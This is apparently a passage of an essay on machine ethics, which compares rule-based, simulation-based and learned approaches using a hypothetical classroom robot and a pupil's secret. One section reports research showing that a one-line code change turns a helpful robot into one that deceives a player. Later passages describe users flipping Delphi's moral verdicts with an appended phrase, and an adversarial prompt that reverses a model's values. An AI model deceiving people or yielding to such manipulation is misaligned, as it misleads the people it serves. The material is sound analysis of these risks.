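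Unlike their previous system, the one Anderson and Anderson (2008) described in *ETHEL* could act. It applied their approach to the care of older people, and they put a version on Nao, a small humanoid robot. According to Sharkey, the robot could decide whether to remind a patient to take a medicine and whether to tell an overseer if the patient did not take it. Both decisions involve a conflict like the one in MedEthEx. A reminder intrudes a little on the patient's autonomy and a report intrudes more, but doing neither may allow harm. According to AZoRobotics, when patients could not manage without their medication, the robot might insist that they take it or report their resistance to a human overseer.

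Nao has no health-care worker beside it to answer questions about each refusal, and it could hardly work out how much a missed dose matters by watching the patient. Somebody must therefore have programmed it with that information beforehand. This is quite feasible for medicines, because a doctor knows roughly what happens if a patient skips a painkiller or a heart drug, and the effects are much the same from week to week.

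### A robot that simulates what would happen

Winfield's rescuing robot, which tried to keep stand-ins for humans out of a hole, chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield's article on Robohub, gives an engineering reason for this choice. A robot can estimate consequences with a simulator, but it is much harder to work out how to build one that follows duties or has virtues.

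*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot design centred on a "consequence engine". For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates what would happen to the robot and anyone nearby, and gives each a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The paper illustrates this with a robot and a woman walking towards a hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
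|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | She falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | She falls in |

The robot then chooses by a short rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, it picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead right and accepts a minor collision, although two other actions would have been safe for it. The rule is written in advance to put the human's safety before the robot's, so the simulation is needed only to find which action does that.

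The physical version used small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a "hole" that existed only in software. The robots standing in for humans could not detect the hole. They drove straight ahead but swerved round obstacles, so the ethical robot could rescue one by getting in its way. Twice a second, a simulator running at about 600 times real speed tested some 30 possible actions, simulating ten seconds ahead for each. The ethical robot did little of its own perceiving because a tracking system supplied every robot's position. An external laptop ran the simulations.

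The robot rescued a single stand-in human in every run. The team also ran 33 trials with two stand-in humans, both starting at the same distance from the hole. The robot saved at least one of them in 19 trials (about 58%), including 3 (9%) in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14. In *On internal models part 2*, Winfield (2014) describes the robot's behaviour in a recording of one such failure as "dithering".

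The robot dithered because nothing in the rule favoured either stand-in, so it tried to save both at once and ran out of time. The engine also chose afresh every half-second, with no memory of its previous choice, which presumably made it easier for the robot to abandon a rescue. The robot's successes depended on luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, and so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first. The robot then went to that one and, if it had time, to the other.

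A line of code could have broken the tie, for instance by always choosing the robot on the left. Winfield and colleagues left it out because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine such a rule.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) used two Nao robots for a later version of the design and gave it more considerations to rank. Four experiments used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which a human's safety comes before obedience and obedience before the robot's own safety. The robot avoided a dangerous spot when left to itself, went there when ordered to, and put off an order while it stopped the other Nao from walking into danger. To keep the robot from switching behaviour over trivial differences, the software overrode its current behaviour only if the best option scored at least 0.2 more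 than the next best. But if two people were in equal danger and rescuing either one scored the same, this rule would not choose between them, and the robot might simply carry on with what it was doing before.

### One changed line

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tested how much they would have to change a helpful robot to make it harmful. In their guessing game, a player, again a Nao, walked to one of two buttons without information about which was correct. A second Nao had that information. It could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one, and its software was written on the assumption that the player would follow its pointing.

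The software scored the predicted outcome for the player and for the robot separately, with the formula

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

where *d* is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Anyone standing on the wrong button gets about 0.08, and anyone a metre or more away from it gets almost exactly 1. What the robot does depends on how the next line of code turns the two scores into one.

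- If the line uses the player's score, the robot helps. It waves its arms and points to the correct button when the player heads for the wrong one, and otherwise leaves the player alone.
- If it uses the robot's own score, the robot competes. It goes to the correct button itself and may block the player's path.
- If it uses the player's score with a minus sign in front, the robot deceives. When the player is heading for the correct button, doing nothing would score about −1 and pointing to the wrong button about −0.08, so the robot points to the wrong button.

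Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of someone tampering with an ethical robot raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars. They worry about unscrupulous manufacturers, settings that users can adjust, and especially hackers, who could do a lot of damage by altering a few rules. They concede that hackers could also attack robots without explicit ethics, but think those robots would be harder to turn into weapons.

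The demonstration convincingly shows how small the change can be. I hesitate to draw the whole conclusion from it, however, because, as the 2017 paper points out, keeping the moral rules in one place also lets people inspect and test them separately from the rest of the robot. A school could at least ask to see the line. If the same preference were spread across millions of learned numbers, tampering with the robot might be more difficult, but it might also be harder to detect.

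In a classroom, the problem would most likely be less dramatic than a hacked car. A company might sell a companion robot that scores outcomes by how well a child is doing, then release an update that scores them by how long the child keeps talking to the robot. If the robot knew which words would make Mia feel safe, it could use them to help her or to keep her talking.

### The two designs in Mia's classroom

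To use the Andersons' method, someone would first have to choose the duties. The medical duties don't fit very well, since they assume a competent adult deciding about his own body, whereas Mia is ten and her secret concerns Jon. A plausible set might be being loyal to Mia, being fair to Jon, and preventing the harm the copying does to both children's learning. An invented scoring might look like this.

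| Robot's action | Faith with Mia | Fairness to Jon | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Tell the teacher | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Urge Mia to tell the teacher | +1 | 0 | +1 |

On these scores, urging Mia rates 3 higher than telling the teacher on the first duty, 1 higher on the second, and the same on the last. No expert needs to settle that comparison, because telling the teacher is not ahead on any duty. Choosing between urging Mia and keeping the secret is harder. Urging her rates 1 lower on two duties and 2 higher on the other, so the robot would need a principle learned from cases.

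Experienced teachers would be the obvious judges of those cases, and a school could collect a few dozen fairly easily. The robot might then handle many ordinary secrets sensibly, such as a surprise for a classmate or a forgotten gym bag. But where experts disagree, as two good teachers might about Mia, the method has no agreed answer to learn from. An adviser could then pass the question to a person, but Mia's teacher is busy.

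A classroom robot would also face many more cases. Three duties with scores from −2 to +2 allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations of differences, of which the medical dilemma used 18. A fourth duty, perhaps towards the teacher, would raise the number to 6,561. The learning program does not need an example of each, but it does need correct scores for each situation that arises. Someone has to judge, for example, whether fairness to Jon is only at −1 if the teacher hears about him from a robot, and whether the robot made a promise by staying silent when Mia begged it not to tell. In the medical program a professional makes such judgments for every patient, but a classroom robot would have to make them itself, using the hearing and eyesight described earlier.

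Winfield's design needs a simulator instead. In the hole experiment, the simulator only had to predict that a robot would keep going in a straight line, and it could correct small errors every half-second. To handle Mia's secret, it would have to predict how she will feel if the teacher calls Jon over, whether Jon will guess who told, and whether she will confide in anyone next month. Ten seconds of lookahead would be far too short. The robot would also have to choose among sentences said in a particular tone, which are harder to list than 30 points on a floor.

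Vanderelst and Winfield expected the model of the human to be perhaps the hardest part of their architecture. They argued that it only has to be as detailed as the robot's job requires, and they cited a robot shop assistant that predicts when to approach a customer. This is reasonable for robots with small jobs. A classroom robot that keeps children from running into an open door could use Winfield's method almost unchanged, but keeping confidences requires a detailed model of a child.

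Even with a perfect simulator, someone would have to state the preferences. The Asimov ranking puts obedience below human safety but doesn't specify whose orders count. If Mia's plea is an order, the robot keeps quiet unless the copying amounts to harm. If the teacher has told it to report copying, it has two conflicting orders. And if all its options scored within 0.2 of one another, a threshold engineers chose to stop a robot from wobbling, the software would not intervene. The robot would go on with whatever it was doing, and Mia would get her wish.

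Robohub published a proposal to get such preferences from the people who will live with the robot. In its example, an older woman named Annie refuses her medication, and readers could vote on how her care robot should respond. In Mia's school, this would mean asking pupils, parents and teachers, who may well want different things from the same robot.

### Narrow domains and attempts to widen them

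Sharkey credits both teams with building systems that worked on actual robots, but she finds the examples "disappointingly limited in their scope". One robot can block the way to a dangerous area, and another can decide whether to press a patient about medicine. She makes the same complaint about Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a rule-based filter for military robots that its developers tested only in constrained simulations. She also objects that programmers effectively determine what Winfield's robot and the governor choose.

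The complaint about scope is hard to dispute. The complaint about programmers applies fully to the rescuing robot, whose preference for humans is written into its rules. It applies less clearly to MedEthEx, whose principle came from cases that ethicists had judged, though the developers still chose the ethicists, the duties and the scale. I don't think relying on other people's choices is a defect in itself. A new teaching assistant also follows a policy on confidences that somebody else wrote, and parents may prefer a robot whose choices can be traced to people they can question. It becomes a defect when the robot meets a situation those people did not foresee.

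The developers reply that their methods can be extended. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2006 that law, business and journalism probably each have their own duties to balance, and that they planned to try the same procedure in other domains. Winfield argued that even minimally ethical robots could be useful. Moor thought that the lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to ethical robots, but that a robot without it might still do well enough in a limited set of situations.

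The Andersons continued their research, and their project page, Machine Ethics, lists a later system called GenEth, work on agents that explain their decisions, and a project on using public opinion in policy decisions. Other groups have often stayed close to the Andersons' original domain, medical ethics. IEAI's *METHAD*, a finished project at the Technical University of Munich, aimed to build a prototype adviser for doctors facing ethical dilemmas in common clinical situations and tested several kinds of machine learning for it.

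ElliQ, a recent companion robot for older people that looks like a desk lamp, has some of EthEl's duties. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) reports that ElliQ can keep track of a user's medications on its own and notify a caregiver if the user is not feeling well. It cannot access the user's financial data, even if the user asks. This last limit is a fixed prohibition that involves no weighing of duties, and it may well be the better design where money is concerned. In Moor's terms, it belongs to an implicit ethical agent. A robot can therefore do part of EthEl's job in people's homes without necessarily weighing duties as EthEl does.

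*A Metaethical Reflection*, by Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner, describes the project closest to Mia's classroom, in which a robot plays a board game against a child and may have to decide whether to deceive the child for the child's own benefit. The researchers asked laypeople and ethics experts what a human should do in different versions of the situation, and used the answers as a foundation for programming the robot. They also studied a robot that teaches an older adult to sort pills. They think it may be justifiable to program robots to follow formal laws or codes, but that too many concerns remain to deploy a robot that tries to reason about ethics like a human. One of their reasons is that some parents are strict and others lenient, so there may be no single right way for a robot to treat a child, even in a board game.

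## How far written rules can reach

The systems in the last section had small jobs, such as advising on 18 possible cases or keeping one or two robots out of a hole, so their designers knew roughly what to expect. A robot in Mia's classroom would need rules for situations that nobody has listed, and critics give four reasons why such rules might fail: the people writing them cannot foresee everything, good moral judgement may not fit into principles at all, sound rules can conflict, and working out the best action may take too long. More work, better machines or a smaller job could reduce a limit in practice, but not a limit in principle, which would hold for any author with any computer.

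### Exceptions to a simple rule

Suppose the school gives its robot the rule "report cheating". A program needs something more definite, so the author writes:

*If a pupil copies a classmate's work, tell the teacher.*

On the first day of a joint assignment, the robot reports half the class, and the author adds an exception for work that the teacher has allowed pupils to do together. Then a pupil who is angry with Jon invents a story about him and the robot passes it on, so the author requires some evidence besides a classmate's word. Mia's whisper calls for a third exception, for things the robot hears in confidence. The rule has become:

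*If a pupil copies a classmate's work, and the teacher has not allowed them to work together, and the robot has evidence besides a classmate's word, and the robot did not learn of the copying in confidence, tell the teacher.*

Each addition is reasonable, but the last one creates a loophole. Jon can privately admit to the robot that he has been copying and ask it to keep the secret, and the robot may then never report him. The exception also fails if Mia wants secrecy because Jon has threatened her, so it needs another exception. The rule already depends on four yes-or-no facts, which makes 16 kinds of situation. Ten such facts would make 1,024, and the rule's author would need a good answer for each.

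In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Stenseke (2023) writes that a rule of the form "if X, do Y" assumes that the machine can recognise X correctly and that Y is the right response to every instance of X. If both conditions hold, following the rule takes almost no computation. The second condition is harder to meet in some jobs than in others. Stenseke notes that for a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, but a social robot in a classroom might fail to recognise countless ways of causing harm. Sharkey has a similar worry about Asimov's laws, which seem to concern short-term physical safety. A robot could also upset a child or do damage that appears years later, and she asks how it would recognise such harm.

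Rules don't have to list every situation, but someone has to interpret the ones that don't. Many laws are vague on purpose, so that courts can apply them to cases the lawmakers never imagined. A school could likewise tell its robot to report copying "when it is serious". Sharkey recounts that Andreas Matthias raised the problem of interpretation about Arkin's ethical governor for military robots. One of the rules of engagement for Kosovo allowed soldiers to use minimum force against a person about to endanger life, if there was no other way to prevent the act. To apply it, a soldier has to judge what the person intends and what else might stop him. The school's robot would have to make the same sort of judgement to decide whether copying was serious.

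A better reply is to add a default, such as "if no rule clearly applies, ask the teacher". This covers any number of unforeseen situations, but only if the robot recognizes that it is in one. In the joint assignment it would not have, because a pupil had copied, so the rule's condition was met, and nothing in the original rule indicated a problem.

In practice, written rules are therefore limited by what their writers can anticipate. If the robot's job is small enough, the writer can go through every case. A classroom will probably always produce cases that no one anticipated, but the school can make the resulting failures less harmful, for instance by having the robot ask the teacher before it makes an accusation.

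### Whether good judgement fits into principles

The original short rule, "report cheating", gets these cases right without exceptions, since pair work isn't cheating and neither is something Jon never did. It does so only because the word "cheating" now contains the judgement that the exceptions spelled out. Philosophers call such words thick because they both describe and evaluate an act. Stenseke reports a long disagreement over whether the description can be separated from the evaluation. Simon Blackburn and R. M. Hare thought it could, in which case a programmer could define cheating in neutral terms. Hilary Putnam and Bernard Williams thought it couldn't.

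John McDowell argued more generally in his 1979 essay *Virtue and Reason* that any set of moral rules, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. In his view, a good person sees which consideration matters most in a situation, and this ability cannot be reduced to a formula. If he is right, even an author with perfect foresight could not write rules that work in every case.

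Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, offers a reason why the exceptions might never end. Particularists hold that moral judgement does not depend on principles. In his view, a fact that favours an act in one situation can count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In one of his examples, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to give it back to you, but not if you stole it from the library. Similarly, Mia's begging the robot to keep quiet is normally a reason for silence, but if she begs because Jon has threatened her, it becomes a reason to fetch the teacher.

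MedEthEx cannot represent such reversals. Its rules set minimum score differences, so a better score on a duty can help an action but never hurt it. Ross's duties work in much the same way, since a promise still counts in favor of keeping it even when other duties outweigh it.

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons because, they claimed, moral judgement cannot be codified, meaning that no list of rules captures it. To replicate human moral judgement, they argued, a machine would need other abilities, such as moral imagination or the ability to perceive a fact as a moral consideration. They held that robots cannot have these abilities even in principle, a claim covered in the later discussion of feeling and understanding.

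Philosophers who defend principles reply that Dancy's examples show only that somebody stated the reason carelessly. On their view, the reason for silence is that Mia freely asked for it, and perhaps a free request always counts in favour of silence. A particularist will answer that "freely" needs further conditions, and that those need more. Examples are unlikely to settle this, because one side can add a condition to every rule and the other can look for a new case. A school needs only a weaker claim, though. A few dozen principles might give acceptable answers in most situations that come up, even if no list fits them all.

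The argument applies to MedEthEx, which learned from cases but could only look for minimum score differences. It is less clear that the argument applies to systems that learn from examples without that restriction. In a large neural network, such as a language model, the same words can push the output one way in one context and the opposite way in another. Face recognition is an encouraging precedent, because software learned from pictures to tell similar faces apart even though hardly anyone could write down how to do it. A trained network is a finite program, so if one ever judged as well as a good teacher, a finite procedure would have captured good judgement, though probably not one that a parent could read as a code of conduct.

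If McDowell and Dancy are right, the rules people write for a machine to apply cannot fully capture moral judgment, even in principle. To conclude that machines themselves are limited, we also need Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's premise that a machine cannot have the abilities people use to make such judgments.

### When two rules conflict

"Keep what children tell you in confidence" and "report copying" are both sensible rules, and in Mia's case the robot cannot follow both. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, write such a conflict as

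O*φ* ∧ O*ψ* ∧ ¬◇(*φ* ∧ *ψ*).

Here O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is possible that", so the formula describes two obligations that cannot both be met. If a robot has one obligation to tell the teacher and another not to, the standard logic of obligation implies a single obligation to do both. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the robot would then be obliged to do everything. Logicians call this normative explosion.

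Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid it by letting a robot suspend a norm at a price. Each norm has a weight. At every time step the robot either keeps a norm or suspends it, and suspending it costs the weight. Later costs count for slightly less, by a factor of 0.99 per step, and the robot chooses the plan with the lowest expected total. The test case was a simulated vacuum cleaner in a home with two rooms and one person, with these weights:

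| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, broken glass on the floor will damage the robot if it vacuums it up and injure a person if she walks in. She changes rooms with a probability of 0.125 per time step. Leaving the glass for one step therefore costs at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, while vacuuming it costs 200, so the robot vacuums. In another scenario, the robot can warn her, but she is on the phone. The probability that she will still be talking when the robot arrives is 0.8, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass there permanently costs another 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts her and leaves the glass.

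These are sensible choices, and the robot could explain them because its norms are explicit. But they depend on every number the designers supplied, including the discount factor, which reduces later costs and looks merely technical. If it were 0.995 instead of 0.99, leaving the glass for good would cost 200 and the total would come to 203.98. The robot would then vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz used discounting to keep the cost of an endless violation finite, and they say it is debatable whether later wrongs should count for less.

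The wording of a norm can matter more than its weight. Suppose the robot in Mia's class has a weight of 5 for keeping confidences and 3 for reporting copying. If the second norm requires that the teacher know about any copying, the robot violates it at every step until it tells her, and permanent silence carries a total penalty of 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. Breaking the confidence is a single act with a penalty of 5, so the robot tells her, even though keeping confidences has the higher weight. If the designer rewrites the first norm as "the teacher does not know the secret", telling her violates that norm forever, for a total penalty of 500, and the robot keeps quiet. Few people at the school would see that this rewording had reversed the decision.

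A school could at least look for conflicts before term starts. *Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata* (2024) describes a method for finding them in a set of norms with time limits. Norms that apply only in the current state are easy to check one state at a time, but persistent norms are harder because they last beyond the state they began in, as a promise to Mia would last beyond the lesson. The method converts persistent norms into short-lived ones, and the size of this conversion grows exponentially with the number of norms. The vacuum cleaner's planning has a similar problem. Four norms can be kept or suspended in 2⁴ = 16 ways at each step, and 20 norms in over a million. Adding a separate norm for every exception therefore makes conflicts harder to resolve.

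The vacuum cleaner's designer also had to supply a complete model of its world, including how likely the person was to change rooms. Anything missing from the model cannot affect the robot's decision. The model includes a phone call, for example, but not whether the call is from a hospital.

Learning does not remove this dependence on the designer. Stenseke quotes Karl Popper's remark that whoever builds a learning machine must decide beforehand "what things are to be taken as similar or equal". A standard result from learning theory shows how much such decisions matter. If at least one candidate principle fits the truth, then

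*n* = (1/*ε*) ln(|*H*|/*δ*)

random examples are enough to find a principle that errs in at most a share *ε* of cases, except with probability *δ*. |*H*| is the number of candidates. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 situations and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into "tell" and "keep quiet". For *ε* = *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives about 14,300 examples, and it would be quicker to write down an answer for each situation. If the designer narrows the search to 1,000 candidate principles, about 200 examples are enough. But then the designer has already taken a view on which facts matter, and if the right principle isn't among the 1,000, the guarantee no longer holds.

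A rule for picking out the relevant facts would need another rule for applying it, and so on without end. People face the same regress and stop it through training and habit, without consulting another rule. This weakens the argument, since a machine could stop the regress with a mechanism too. Sharkey reports Malle's suggestion of a flexible network in which features of the surroundings activate the relevant norms, so that the robot needn't compare an event with everything it has stored. She points out that he describes what such a robot would need but has not built one.

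Conflict between rules is only a practical limit, because any complete ranking or set of weights, plus a rule for ties, will produce a decision. A formal method cannot supply the reasons for preferring one set of weights to another, but a human assistant doesn't get those reasons from logic either. It is less clear whether judging relevance is a limit in practice or in principle. Nobody has shown that a machine could not learn which facts matter in a classroom, but the methods described here work only after a person has decided which facts matter.

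### Too many plans to compare

Even if the school has agreed on its values and the robot can predict the future perfectly, the robot may still be unable to find the best thing to do because it has too many options. Stenseke isolates this problem by imagining an oracle that returns the moral value of any plan in a single step. A robot choosing one action out of four consults the oracle four times. Choosing a plan with several actions is harder because the plan's value can depend on which actions it combines and in what order.

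Take four actions open to the robot in Mia's class: ask Mia a question, look at the two exercise books, quieten Jon, and tell the teacher. Looking at the books before telling the teacher is clearly different from telling her first. If the robot uses each action at most once, there are 4 plans with one action, 4 × 3 = 12 with two, 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 with three and 24 with all four, which makes 64. If order didn't matter there would be only 15. For longer lists of actions, with a computer that checks a billion ordered plans per second, the numbers grow like this:

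| Possible actions | Plans if order is ignored | Plans if order matters | Time to check the ordered plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | less than a microsecond |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | a hundredth of a second |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 3.6 trillion | about an hour |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | about 210 years |

Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve it grows this fast. A computer twenty times faster would let the robot consider plans only about one action longer. If knowing the value of one plan doesn't help predict the value of another, no method can guarantee finding the best plan without checking them all.

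Settling for an approximate answer often helps, but not always. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. A babysitter who watches a child learns the child's location and mood. Once she looks away, that information goes out of date and the child may get into mischief. This is an example of the restless bandit problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that the problem is, in general, intractable even to approximate, under assumptions that nearly all computer scientists accept. A robot dividing its attention among 25 pupils faces a similar problem.

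The main reply to these proofs is that people still manage to run kindergartens every day. The proofs concern the worst case, and real children have habits that a babysitter can learn. People also use rules as shortcuts, such as stopping at a red light without working out whether stopping does the most good this time. Stenseke cites experiments by Joshua Greene and colleagues in which an extra mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other moral judgements, which suggests that weighing consequences takes more effort. Rules can save machines computation too. Stenseke also cites an analysis by Lindner and colleagues in which checking whether a plan contains a forbidden action took time proportional to the plan's length, while the utilitarian check was intractable.

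Two rules of thumb would help the robot in Mia's class. If it must ask Mia a question and look at the books before telling the teacher about the copying, only 25 of the 64 plans remain. The robot tells the teacher in ten of these and leaves her out of the other fifteen.

Shortcuts have a weakness that Stenseke calls "optimistic conservatism". People trust a familiar rule because it has survived, but it may have survived only because everyone follows it, while a better rule went untried. A teacher has at least used her habits with children for years, and she can drop one that works badly. A rule of thumb that an engineer wrote last month has no such record, so a school would have reason to try it on small matters first.

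Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This limit holds in principle, but it rules out only perfection, and it applies to human teachers too. He also proposes that a moral theory meant to guide action should not require more computation than its followers can perform. By that standard, the robot's choice about Mia should be compared with what a competent teacher would do in the same half minute.

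## Learning norms from people and text

Mia presumably learned that copying is wrong in a test but fine in pair work by watching her classmates and hearing some of them being told off. Nobody gave her a list of classroom rules with all their exceptions. Many people who think robots could make value-laden decisions want them to learn in much the same way, so that nobody has to foresee every case.

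In *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (Robohub, 2015), Malle speculates that people know more norms than words, and he invites readers to pick ten words from a dictionary and count the norms that each brings to mind. Most of these norms vary with the setting. Speaking up is welcome in some conversations and rude in others, and people adjust without effort. Norms change over time too, as Sarathy (2019) points out in *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty*, so even a complete list would go out of date.

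Malle described two ways children pick up norms. They notice what people regularly do and how strongly others react when someone does something else, and adults teach them by showing, telling and demanding. He thought a robot could learn in both ways. Since it wouldn't have years of family life to observe, he suggested that it watch films and television, with people helping to label what it saw. He also thought each robot would need only a small share of human norms, since a robot in a home for older people, for example, can do its job without knowing how to behave in a kindergarten.

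### Storing a norm with its setting

To learn norms this way, a robot needs a format for storing them. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle propose one in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*. They had first asked 100 people to look at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library and a boardroom, and type what one is supposed to do, may do or may not do there. For each scene, they took the seven actions people most often said one was supposed to do. Across the eight scenes, 95% of these actions came up for only one scene.

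Each stored norm has a setting, an action, a label (obligatory, forbidden or permitted) and two numbers between 0 and 1, written [*α*, *β*]. The first number is the support for the norm in the evidence. The second is 1 minus the support against it, and the gap between them is the remaining uncertainty. In the researchers' library example, the obligation to be quiet has [0.9, 1], so it is well supported. The ban on talking has [0.3, 0.6], so the evidence for and against it is weak.

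Each new observation moves both numbers part of the way towards 1 if it supports the norm, or towards 0 if it counts against it. Suppose Mia's robot is learning whether pupils may look at a classmate's book during pair work, and each observation moves the numbers by a fifth of the remaining distance. The robot sees two signs that they may, then one that they may not.

| Observation | *α* | *β* | Gap |
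|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| For | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| For | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Against | 0.288 | 0.8 | 0.512 |

Each observation shrinks the gap by a fifth, whether it supports the norm or contradicts it. After many observations of an evenly split class, the robot would have a narrow interval near the middle, while a robot that had observed nothing would still have [0, 1]. A single probability of 0.5 could not distinguish a disputed norm from an unknown one. The format also lets designers weight sources by reliability, so a teacher's remark could count for more than a pupil's.

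Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. One agent always identified its surroundings correctly, and the other was unsure near the door. The evidence came from a second survey, which asked 360 people whether actions were permitted, prescribed or prohibited in the pictures. Of the people asked, 42% thought talking was permitted in the library, and everyone thought it was permitted in the boardroom. For talking in the library, the first agent ended with the interval [0.27, 0.64], which includes the 42% figure. The second ended with [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but excludes that figure, because it had counted some of the boardroom evidence towards the library. There was no evidence about drinking in the library, so the first agent kept [0, 1], but the second ended with [0.29, 0.89].

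This is worrying for a classroom, where pair work and tests happen in the same room. A robot that missed the teacher's announcement could learn the wrong norm and become more confident of it with every pupil it watched. The demonstration also covered only permissions, and the agents received survey answers, so they did not have to interpret what people were doing.

### What watching people leaves out

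*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) explains why observation is not enough to learn norms. It defines a norm as an instruction that enough people in a community follow and also demand that others follow. Watching behaviour mostly reveals what people do, not what they demand of others. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm.

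Prohibitions are even harder to learn, because obeying them often produces no visible behavior. A robot could spend a year in a class where nobody reads anyone else's diary and get no evidence that anyone would mind. People's reactions help, but people seldom praise others for doing what everyone expects, and they express disapproval least often in well-behaved communities, which are where a robot should be learning. In the paper's classroom example, a robot that watched pupils and teachers without distinguishing their roles would conclude that the teacher was breaking the norms. Copying might also be common in Mia's class even though most of the pupils would say it was wrong.

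The paper therefore recommends a hybrid in which designers give the robot a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, and the robot updates them from instructions, behaviour, its consequences and people's reactions, and by asking for advice. Designers still write rules, but their role is smaller. Pupils could also teach the robot bad norms. The paper mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016, and relies on the rest of the community to correct such lessons. Some ten-year-olds would surely try the same thing, and correcting the robot would depend on their teacher noticing.

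### From stories to language models

Text can fill some of these gaps, since people write about broken norms and their consequences. In 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison used stories to train a simulated agent for a single scenario, fetching medicine from a pharmacy. Stealing the medicine was quickest, but the agent earned rewards for following the sequence of events in stories people had written about such errands, so it learned to wait and pay. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements, largely from Americans. Delphi could respond to situations that nobody had listed, but users soon found that adding "if it makes everyone happy" to a question could reverse its answer, even on genocide.

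Robots now often get such judgements from a general-purpose language model that also takes in images. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can work. The model receives a picture of the scene, a short description of the robot's role, an action the robot might take, and a "constitution", which is a list of rules in ordinary language. It is then asked whether the action violates the rules. In one example, a robot chef is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model labels this a violation, gives the fire hazard as the reason, cites the relevant rule and proposes turning off the stove first.

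In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because nobody could program laws written in English. This objection no longer applies. Sermanet and colleagues suggest checking instructions with a separate, protected model that can stop them before they reach the robot's body, but they did not build the whole system.

The rules still need interpreting. One of their constitutions, which software generated from images, has 18 rules. The fifth is to communicate concerns to the appropriate personnel, and the twelfth is to respect people's privacy. In Mia's case the fifth favours telling the teacher and the twelfth favours silence, and the list does not rank them. The language model will still give an answer, but a school cannot inspect how it weighs the two rules, because that depends on its training. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner had a weight for each norm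 that anyone could look up.

Commercial systems have a similar structure. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that observes the room, talks to people and plans, and a second model that turns its instructions into movement. The developer, Google DeepMind, has a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, for whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when uncertain. Parada calls the reasoning model the company's safest robotics model so far on benchmarks for following safety constraints and detecting people nearby, but her announcement includes no scores.

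### Agreement with common opinion

A high score on a moral test may mean that a model's verdicts match most people's, that it gives good reasons for them, or that a robot running on it acts on those verdicts. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

ASIMOV, the benchmark that Sermanet and colleagues built, mainly measures the first. They generated scenes from photographs and hospital injury reports, had people vote on whether an action was undesirable, and counted how often a model agreed with the votes. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed in 83.6% of cases without a constitution and 87.7% with the best one. The headline figure of 84.3% is lower because it averages normal use with an "adversarial" mode, in which the researchers told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed. In that mode, the constitution raised agreement from 33.6% to 80.9%. The constitution therefore helped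 only a little in normal use but a lot when the model had been tampered with. Both comparisons slightly favour the constitution because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question.

The best constitution is also nearly 300,000 characters long. A language model expanded it from about 12,500 by repeatedly inventing a case in which a rule fails and amending the rule, which automates what happened to "report cheating" in the last section. Asimov's three laws, at 370 characters, scored 85.1% in normal use, and ten rounds of amendments lowered that to 81.5%. A school would probably do better with a one-page constitution that parents can read.

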